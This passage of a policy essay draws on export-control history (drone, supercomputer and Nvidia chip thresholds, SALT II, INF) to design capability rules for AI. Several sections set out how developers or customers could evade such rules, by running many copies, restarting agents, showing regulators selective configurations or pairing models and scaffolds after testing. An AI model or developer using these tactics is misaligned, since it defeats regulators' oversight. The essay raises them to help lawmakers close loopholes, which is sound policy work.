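In July 2020 the United States adopted the 800 km/h line as national policy, under which slower drones would overcome the presumption of denial. The change affected the Predator, the Reaper and the much larger Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. It made speed a third condition of the rule, which reduced the number of systems in the strictest category. The Biden administration kept the policy.

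A presidential memorandum on 3 January 2025 allowed more case-by-case approvals of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets for "certain partners with strong export control systems", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). On 15 September the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the regime exempts. The change made more than 100 Reaper-type drones available to Saudi Arabia, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). An American official told Reuters that the United States aimed to become the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", as Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

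In late 2026 the old threshold still applies to some exports but not others. The MTCR's website still lists drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km in the strictest category. The United States has reinterpreted the rules to exempt its large military drones from that treatment, but its Commerce Department still uses the same two numbers for civilian drones. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) let companies send some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies without an individual licence, but only if they can't carry 500 kg for 300 km.

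A second rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in August, raised another threshold from 30 minutes of flight to three hours. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, civilian drones below the new threshold no longer need a licence for most destinations if their range is under 300 km and they contain no specially controlled equipment. The rule is stricter for cheap drones with advanced cameras or navigation equipment, because a buyer could remove the equipment and use it elsewhere. China, which isn't a member of the regime, announced revised drone controls in October that also use a three-hour threshold, according to Chen (2026), *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*.

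### An outdated definition or a weaker rule

Ford defends the 2020 change by arguing that a slow surveillance drone poses little of the nuclear danger the regime was meant to prevent. Under the old reading, members gave up a growing market to suppliers outside the regime, who sold similar drones with fewer precautions. He argues more broadly that even wise rules deteriorate when they rest on fixed technical parameters. He says this is why the State Department tried to define irresponsible behaviour in cyberspace by its effects instead of by the tools used.

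His view of the risk has some support. Observers have warned for decades that someone could convert large drones into cruise missiles, but the Congressional Research Service notes that RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 played down this risk. The drones could still spread chemical or biological agents, which hardly requires high speed. A speed threshold therefore suits the regime's original nuclear purpose better than the wider purpose it adopted in 1993.

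The main objection is that relaxing the controls sets a precedent. Vann Van Diepen, who led the US government's work on the regime from 1991 to 2006, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise doing the same for conventionally armed missiles, since armies increasingly use those too. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, he writes that the January 2025 memorandum makes it harder for Washington to object when other governments use the same discretion to supply America's adversaries. He also expects the exports it allows to help foreign competitors of American manufacturers.

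The 800 km/h test adopted in 2020 was public and measurable, and another government could copy it without exempting cruise missiles. It corrected a definition that had become too broad, although the United States adopted it without the other members' consent. The 2025 change, under which drones are reviewed like fighter aircraft, removes the published speed test and leaves each sale to American policy. The Washington Institute (2025) welcomed the September announcement but noted that it was not yet clear which drones the government would sell, or to whom. Officials still have to consider the risk of spreading weapons of mass destruction, but a foreign government can't tell from the policy which sales the United States would refuse.

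### Could AI systems make similar trades?

We can only infer whether AI capabilities trade off in this way, because nobody has found an equation that converts skill into autonomy as the rocket equation relates payload to range. But a developer that keeps one property below its legal threshold might make up for it in several ways with more of something else.

Extra copies can make up for low skill if the user can recognise a success. Suppose a hacking agent breaks into a certain kind of system 10 percent of the time. If attempts are independent, 22 copies have a 90 percent chance that at least one gets in (1 − 0.9^22). The agent might fail a test that requires it to match a professional, even though the 22 copies together would be as dangerous as an agent that passed. Copies help much less if they all fail for the same reason.

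Running an agent repeatedly might similarly make up for a limit on its autonomy. If a developer stops an agent after four hours to keep it under an eight-hour threshold, a customer could write a short program that restarts it with its notes from the previous run. This would work best on jobs that divide into separate pieces. A regulator could disregard the time limit when measuring what the agent can do, as the MTCR disregards a drone's operating restrictions.

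An AI model's skill and running cost could trade off much as a missile's range and payload do. The model might match experts only when it reasons for a long time about each step, which makes long projects slow and expensive. With less reasoning, it might finish those projects but make more mistakes than an expert. A developer could submit the first configuration as evidence that the model isn't autonomous and the second as evidence that it isn't skilled, even if it is both at a setting in between.

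An AI law could follow the missile rule's "capable of" wording and cover a system if any available configuration meets all three thresholds at once. Finding that configuration would be harder than calculating a missile's range with 500 kg on board, because testers would have to try different scaffolds, reasoning budgets and numbers of copies. The law would also have to cap the computation testers could use, because even a weak agent might meet the thresholds with enough copies.

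## Computer and chip export controls: products built to pass the rule

The missile regime has kept the same two numbers since 1987. Export limits on computers and chips go out of date much faster, because ordinary products keep improving and manufacturers design new ones to stay just under them. The United States has had to raise its limits repeatedly and change what it measures several times.

### Composite theoretical performance

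In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to send powerful computers to many countries. A computer counted as powerful if its composite theoretical performance exceeded a limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The calculation started with each processor's peak rate R and adjusted it for the word length WL, the number of bits in the numbers the processor handled:

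adjusted rate = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit processor counted at its full rate, and a 32-bit processor at two-thirds of its rate. If several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75 percent. Four 64-bit processors that each performed a billion operations a second therefore scored 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, explained that this figure described raw speed, not how well a computer ran any particular application.

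The limit depended on the destination. For civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia, it rose five times in six years:

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase, or a doubling about every 15 months. The government was mostly raising the limit to keep up with commercial computers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the 28,000 limit into effect, gave the computer industry's technological progress as the reason. By then desktop machines had caught up with the old limits. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a computer that export rules treated as a supercomputer.

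A 1997 law made it harder for the controls to keep up with faster computers. It required the president to report to Congress and wait 180 days before relaxing part of the controls. If the speed of ordinary computers doubled every 15 months, it would rise by about a third during the wait. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because it controlled individual machines. A buyer could link many slower computers that needed no licence into a cluster. When the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, people had already built clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. According to GAO, government experts and the industry also agreed that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" measure, so raising the limit to match the clusters would not have been enough.

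GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised the increase in the export limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The government had justified the increase mainly by how widely available such computers were, and GAO wanted a more thorough analysis. A limit based on availability restricts whatever is still rare, which may not be what is most dangerous.

### Adjusted peak performance

The replacement came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula, called adjusted peak performance (APP), is a weighted sum:

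APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Each R is the peak rate of one processor, in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. At the time, vector processors were mostly in purpose-built supercomputers. According to GAO (2006), the president told Congress that the new measure was easier to calculate and better at separating high-end, special-order machines from the rest.

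If every processor performs 0.012 trillion operations a second, a computer with 16 ordinary processors scores 16 × 0.3 × 0.012, or about 0.06, and one with 16 vector processors scores about 0.17. The first limit was 0.75, so a manufacturer could put up to 208 ordinary processors in a computer without needing a licence, but only 69 vector processors.

The new formula came more than five years after GAO's report, and it did not solve the problem of clusters. It leaves out processors that communicate only over a local network, so a buyer could still link uncontrolled machines. Its limit also went out of date, and by 2018 governments had raised it from 0.75 to 29.

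### Two conditions for AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, began to restrict the chips that developers use to train AI. Under the new rule, a company needed a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip met two conditions:

- Its processing performance was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

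The first figure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100, the most widely used AI chip at the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and had a connection speed of exactly 600, so it met both conditions.

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The rule applied only to chips with both fast processing and fast connections, so it covered chips suited to this work and exempted gaming cards, whose connections were slow. It also meant Nvidia could avoid the rule by reducing either speed below its threshold.

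Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it cut the connection speed of its next chip, the H100, from 900 to 400 and sold the result as the H800. The H800 scored about 15,800 on processing performance, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence because of its slower connection.

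Slower connections between chips delayed customers more when their chips spent more time exchanging data. If an A100 spends 10 percent of a job exchanging data, cutting the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second makes the exchange take 50 percent longer and the whole job 5 percent longer. If an H100 spends the same share, replacing it with an H800 would make the job take 12.5 percent longer. Engineers can recover some of that time by letting chips calculate while they wait for data. DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s in under two months.

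### Adding chip area

The bureau revised the rule in October 2023, about 11 months after the A800 appeared, and the changes took effect on 17 November. One aim was to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The revision dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance density, the chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres.

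A data-centre chip could now fall under the rule in four ways. The first two put it in the stricter group and the other two in a less strict group, for which some exports needed only advance notice to the government.

| Group | Processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
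| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip was covered if it met any one row, so a manufacturer could no longer escape the rule by weakening a single feature. The density measure also made it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a chip. If a company cut an A100 design in half and sold two small chips for the customer to combine, each would score only 2,496 on processing performance. But each would also have half the area, so its density would stay at about 6 and it would still fall in the stricter group.

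Nvidia responded with the H20, which became public in November 2023.

| | A100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Processing performance (× 16) | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| Memory speed | 2.0 terabytes a second | 4.0 terabytes a second |
| Connection speed | 600 gigabytes a second | 900 gigabytes a second |

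The A100 falls in the stricter group on either measure. The H20 stays out of the third row because its processing performance is 1.3 percent below 2,400, and out of the fourth because its density is below 3.2. Nvidia got the density so low by making a full-sized H100 chip and disabling most of its processing units, which still counted towards the area.

The rule treated gaming cards more leniently. A card not designed or marketed for data centres fell into the stricter group only if its processing performance reached 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored about 5,300. By the end of December, Nvidia had announced a version for China, the 4090 D, which had about a tenth fewer processing cores and scored about 4,700.

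### Why the H20 was still useful

The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was twice as fast as the A100's. Memory speed matters most when a model is answering questions. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits in the H20's 96. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 48.

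By the rule's measure, though, the H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's performance. That figure fairly described its performance in training, where processing speed matters more, and in serving many users at once, because the chip can then produce a token for each user every time it reads the weights. But reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and their long chains of text made memory speed matter much more, which changed the H20's most valuable use.

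### A new definition of advanced memory

In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) changed two definitions that concern memory. The first change added a control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in AI chips like the H20. The control covers stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The H20 uses HBM3 stacks, which move about 7.

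The other definition determines which Chinese memory factories American companies can supply with equipment. Since October 2022, a factory had counted as advanced if it made memory chips with a "half-pitch" (half the distance between repeating lines on the chip) of 18 nanometres or less. That number had become partly a marketing label, and manufacturers could measure it in different ways. Industry analysts put one process at CXMT, China's largest maker of this kind of memory, at 18.5 nanometres, just above the rule's limit.

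The new definition used properties that a laboratory can measure on a finished chip. A chip counted as advanced if each memory cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell-area limit closely matches the old half-pitch limit of 18 nanometres. A typical cell's area is six times the square of the half-pitch, which at 18 nanometres is 6 × 0.018², or 0.00194 square micrometres.

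By the same arithmetic, an 18.5-nanometre cell covers about 0.00205 square micrometres and would still have been too large to count. Choosing a measure that manufacturers couldn't relabel had taken 26 months, but the bureau changed the figures again only six weeks later, in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, which corresponds to a half-pitch of almost 21 nanometres, and lowered the density limit to 0.20.

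The January 2025 rule also dealt with companies that order chips from a factory on behalf of a hidden customer, which is how AI chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC ended up with Huawei. The rule required factories to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless the designer or a trusted packaging company showed otherwise. One way to do so is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Few export control thresholds have a schedule like this. It lets manufacturers plan and spares the government some revisions, but it works only if officials guess the pace of progress correctly.

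The control on memory stacks applied only to stacks sold separately, so Nvidia could still ship 96 gigabytes of the same memory to China inside each H20 chip.

### The H20 needs a licence after all

On 9 April 2025, about 17 months after the H20 became public, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its connection speed or a combination of the two. This brought back connection speed, which the bureau had dropped from its test in 2023.

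The government set these limits in letters to companies, not in a published rule. Letters take effect at once, but competitors and foreign governments can't read them. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the restriction stopped its sales, and it wrote off $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments.

Within months Nvidia had another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in August 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes a second, under the new limit of 1,400. The chip used the cheaper kind of memory found in gaming cards, and Chinese companies showed little interest in it.

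Three months after blocking the H20, US officials said they would approve export licences for it and for AMD's similar MI308, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits.

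| | Limit | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 21,000 | 15,832 | 20,800 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 6,500 | 4,800 | 6,000 |

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* reports that the H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20 and faster memory. The government changed its policy by setting the limits just above two existing products and naming both in the rule, so no manufacturer had to redesign anything to benefit.

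A chip gets the easier review only if it is below both limits. Otherwise, it faces a presumption of denial. The 2022 rule, by contrast, restricted a chip only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could escape the rule by cutting connection speed alone.

The January rule also has several conditions that would make another A800 or H20 difficult to sell. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports of each product to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, measured in total processing performance. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its export limit would be zero. If a model's specifications have changed since its launch, the exporter must explain why.

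The definitions also require any data path between the processor and its memory to count towards either memory speed or connection speed, so a designer can't hide a fast path by calling it something else. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm its processing performance, memory speed and capacity, and connection speed. The exporter must report the connection speed, but the rule doesn't limit it.

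By May 2026 the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but no chips had arrived, partly because of Beijing's security concerns (TechRepublic, *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026). In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

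Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in a single quarter, but stopped shipments in November even though it still had American approval, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The decision came days after the company's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, left. The same day, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

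### Renting chips instead of buying them

All of these rules concerned physical chips. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling access to computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it couldn't legally import by renting them in a third country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this as a path of least resistance around the chip controls.

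The bureau had closed part of the gap by requiring a licence for chips going to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips would be located. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied. But a Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips for its own data centre and rent them to a Chinese company.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers that case. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, the equivalent of 758 H200s. The requirement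 also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Operators already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, which share resources and balance their work as one system. For rented AI chips, this addresses the objection about clusters that GAO raised in 2000. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the commerce secretary considers the risk that chips will be sent on from there higher than normal.

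The new threshold still leaves considerable computing power available. With 757 H200s at 40 percent of their peak speed, a Chinese company could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in a little over a year. It might also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, none of which would exceed the export threshold alone. Training one model across all ten would be difficult, and linking the sites might make them subject to the rule. But a company that only wanted to run copies of a finished model wouldn't need to link them.

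The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill includes one measure that would give Congress 30 days to block individual chip licences and another that would track smuggled chips, according to Forkast.

### How long each gap stayed open

| Revision | Gap it closed | How long the gap lasted | What remained or opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | A measure of computer speed that experts considered invalid | Over 5 years after GAO's report | Clusters of uncontrolled machines |
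| October 2023 | Fast chips with slower connections (A800, H800) | 11 months | Chips with fast memory (H20) |
| December 2024 | Memory factories classified by a label | 26 months | Cells slightly above the new limit |
| January 2025 | Those cells, and orders placed for hidden customers | Six weeks for the cells | Fast memory inside finished AI chips |
| April 2025 | Fast memory inside the H20 | 17 months | Chips just below the new memory limit |
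| January 2026 | None, as the revision relaxed the rule | | Legal sales of much faster chips |
| November 2026 | Rented chips in third countries | 49 months after the first chip rule | Small or unlinked data centres |

Nvidia needed about a month to respond to each of the first two chip rules, and the government took 11 and 17 months to respond to Nvidia's new chips. This is partly because a company can change a chip by disabling parts of an existing design, while a government has to notice the new product, work out whether it is dangerous, agree on a measure and draft the rule. The bureau did not have to wait for public comments, since export control law lets it change rules without them.

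The delay matters because chips that reach China before a rule changes stay there. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s and released it in December 2024, by which time Nvidia needed a licence to sell H800s to China.

### Did the controls work?

Chinese developers have provided some of the best evidence that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. China also struggled to replace the missing chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions worldwide.

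Smuggling reduced the effect of the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Johnson reports that the company Megaspeed had $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips involved may have gone to China. A limit in a product definition does not prevent smuggling, because the rule already clearly covers the smuggled chips.

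Huang has long argued that the controls backfired. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Technopolis News reports that in April 2026 he called giving up that market a disservice to the United States. He had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but events have partly supported it. According to James, Chinese manufacturers had taken over most of the market by the time China let in the first H200s.

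That doesn't show that the controls caused the shift, or that lifting them would have prevented it. China was paying to develop its own chip industry long before 2022. When the US offered it better chips in 2026, China held up the deliveries for months, which suggests that it wanted independence from Nvidia anyway. Having a domestic industry also doesn't mean that China has as much computing power as it would have had with unrestricted imports.

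The costs to American companies are easier to measure. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied export controls on Chinese customers more broadly. They found that affected American suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value and didn't make up for the lost customers elsewhere.

Both sides cite DeepSeek. Critics of the controls say the company became more efficient because it had to. Supporters point out that it trained on chips the 2022 rule should have covered. The supporters' argument fits the dates better, but both could be true, because engineers with fewer chips did have a stronger reason to use them well.

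### What this means for a rule on AI capabilities

A chip's parameters are fixed when it leaves the factory, and the manufacturer lists them in a data sheet. Two laboratories that test the same H200 should get nearly the same figures. Officials still needed several attempts to write a lasting definition for chips. A legislature should expect to need more for AI, because a model's skill and autonomy can change with its scaffold, so no data sheet can list them in the same way.

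A regulator of AI capabilities would also have less time to respond than chip regulators did. If the time horizons of leading AI agents keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about eightfold in 11 months, the time regulators took to respond to Nvidia's A800 chip, and about 26-fold in 17 months, the time they took to respond to the H20. AI developers can also respond to a rule faster than Nvidia did, because turning off a tool or shortening a session takes minutes and requires no manufacturing.

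Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could keep everything that made the A100 valuable except some connection speed, much as Colt kept everything but a few fittings on its rifle. The later rules applied strict treatment to chips that met any of several tests, and Nvidia had to cut most of the H20's processing power to avoid them all. A law on AI could usefully borrow this use of several tests, restricting systems that are strong in all three properties and also those with an extreme score on one that matters for a particular harm.

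The H20 also shows that a property missing from the list can become the important one. For AI, that could be speed, running cost or the number of copies a company can afford to run, none of which is part of autonomy, breadth or skill. An agency that can add a property quickly would be better placed than one that must wait for a new statute. In an emergency, the agency could help by sending letters to individual companies, as long as it published the new limit soon afterwards.

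AI regulation could also have a counterpart to the cap on exports as a share of American sales. A regulator could base exemptions on the versions of a model that most customers run, not on one that the developer built for the test and hardly anyone uses. The November rule's provision on changes in use is another useful precedent, because a customer can turn a passive product into an autonomous one after buying it.

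The United States has tried only once to apply export controls to AI models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold based on training compute rather than on what the models could do. The government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and removed the entry for model weights from the control list in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

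The United States couldn't take back the H800s already in Chinese data centres, but regulators could apply a corrected rule to AI models already in use if developers run them on their own servers. A developer can change or restrict such a model, or withdraw it from every customer, on the day the rule takes effect. It can't do this once it has published the weights.

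## Checking that a property is absent and stays absent

Under a combination rule, a company gets lighter treatment by showing that its system lacks one of the listed properties. The regulator needs to know that the system lacks the property and that nobody will add it later. Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when the same type of bomber could carry either ordinary bombs or long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

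### Bombers that had to look different

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. One of its ceilings allowed each side a combined 1,320 multiple-warhead missile launchers and heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 km. Heavy bombers not equipped for such missiles counted only towards a higher ceiling, which covered nearly all strategic weapons.

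Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could inspect the other's airfields, so both relied mainly on satellites. FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) therefore counted every bomber of a type as a carrier once a country had equipped one of them for long-range cruise missiles, unless the bomber looked different. In general the difference had to be "functionally related", meaning a visible feature that showed the aircraft could not perform that role. The Soviet Union promised to make such changes to 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers.

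The treaty's rule was looser for four types of bomber that the two countries already had, including the American B-52. Any difference visible from outside was enough to separate the cruise missile carriers of these types from the rest. The US Air Force chose "strakelets", small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. According to GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), the Air Force planned to convert 105 of its B-52Gs and leave 67 unconverted. The strakelets kept those 67 from counting towards the ceiling of 1,320.

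The Air Force also planned to put strakelets on all 96 of its newer B-52H bombers for $35 million, or about $365,000 per aircraft. GAO thought this might be a waste because the B-52H already had visibly larger engines than other B-52s, as the Soviet Union had recognised in the negotiations, and the Air Force was converting every B-52H anyway. GAO suggested that a special marking might be enough if the aircraft needed any distinguishing feature. GAO lists its recommendation to hold off on the strakelets as implemented.

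A fairing or a painted mark identifies the bombers that a government has declared, but it doesn't stop the government from secretly fitting missiles to a bomber that lacks one. A functional difference gives more assurance because the government would have to rebuild the aircraft before fitting missiles to it. When two things looked the same in satellite images, the treaty applied the stricter classification to both. For example, it counted every launcher at two Soviet missile fields as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles, although some held single-warhead missiles, because the silos looked alike.

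Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, but both honoured it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That November the United States openly broke the treaty's ceiling of 1,320 by putting one more B-52 with cruise missiles into service.

An AI law could copy SALT II's default and count every broad, skilled model as autonomous unless its developer can point to something that prevents it from acting. A service with no connection to outside tools would have a better claim to an exemption than an agent with approval prompts that a customer can switch off. But SALT II counted a converted bomber from the day it left the workshop, and a satellite might see it leave. Converting a chatbot into an agent can take minutes and involves no visible physical change.

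### A banned missile from two kinds of test

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was a combination rule. It banned missiles that were launched from the ground and could fly between 500 and 5,500 km. Missiles with the same range were legal on ships and aircraft. The treaty let countries test those missiles from a fixed launcher on land, as long as they did not intend to base them on land.

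In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the head of US intelligence, accused Russia of exploiting this exception to develop the 9M729 cruise missile (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). The table shows how the American account fits the treaty's two conditions.

| Launcher | Under 500 km | Over 500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, on land | Allowed | Allowed only for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 this way. |
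| Mobile, on land | Allowed. Russia tested the 9M729 this way too. | Banned. The United States did not claim to have seen such a test. |

Together, the two kinds of test gave Russia a missile that could fly the banned distance from a mobile launcher. The long flights would have broken the treaty if Russia already planned to base the missile on land, but an observer could not see that plan. Coats said Russia was also testing similar, legal missiles at the same site, and probably expected them to conceal the violation.

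Russia denied that its 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty. In January 2019 Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile and artillery forces, told reporters that the missile could fly only 480 km, the state news agency TASS reported in *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*. He said that exercises in 2017 had confirmed the distance, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Russia also displayed the missile's container and launcher. It said the 9M729 was about half a metre longer than an older, legal missile because it had a larger warhead and different guidance, not because it carried more fuel.

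In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, the nuclear weapons analyst Pavel Podvig (2019) considered it especially important that General Matveyevsky had said every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, other than intercontinental missiles, stayed below the treaty's limit. This was false if the American account was right, and Podvig urged the United States to say so directly, though he did not expect it to.

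The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but its meeting in November 2016 made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a military source who said that a 9M729 fired by Russia had flown more than 1,200 km before hitting Ukraine. That would be two and a half times the range Russia had declared. The report supports the American account but does not settle the matter, because the source is anonymous and Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended.

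An AI developer could split up its tests in the same way. It might sell an expert model only as a passive chatbot, and separately sell an agent that works for days but runs on a much weaker model. Each product lacks one property. But if the agent's scaffold also accepts the expert model, the company can create a long-running expert agent by changing a line in a settings file. A regulator who tested only the two products would miss this. Developers should have to disclose which of their models work with which of their scaffolds, so that testers can try the strongest pair.

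### Autonomy and skill that arrive after approval

Phrases such as "can easily be modified" cover what people can do with a model on the day of approval, but scaffolds keep improving afterwards, even if the model stays the same. In 2024 researchers at Princeton University gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo an interface for searching, editing and running code, without changing the model's weights. It solved 12.5 percent of a large set of real software problems, compared with 1.3 percent when it could only read some relevant files and write an answer.

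Wider permissions can also add autonomy. By ticking a box, a customer can let an agent that only drafted payments for a person to send start sending them itself.

Further training can add skill, often cheaply. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving finished models, including fine-tuning, better prompts and the use of tools. Most of those they could measure improved performance on the relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than one percent as much as the original training. These figures come from older models and particular tests, so they may not hold for today's models, but they suggest that a regulator should not assume a little extra training has a small effect. Further training can also restore dangerous knowledge that a developer tried to remove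 through unlearning.

Breadth is probably the hardest property to add to a system that never had it. Retraining AlphaFold to write software or negotiate a contract would be expensive, because it learned nothing about either. Narrowness is therefore a fairly dependable reason to exempt a system that its developer trained for one job from the start. But a general model instructed to discuss only recipes is still broad, and a customer who gets around the instructions can use its other abilities.

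Further training changes the model itself, while a new scaffold or permission changes only the system around it. A law that required fresh approval only for a new model would miss new scaffolds and permissions, which are the usual ways a system gains autonomy.

### Assembling the combination from permitted parts

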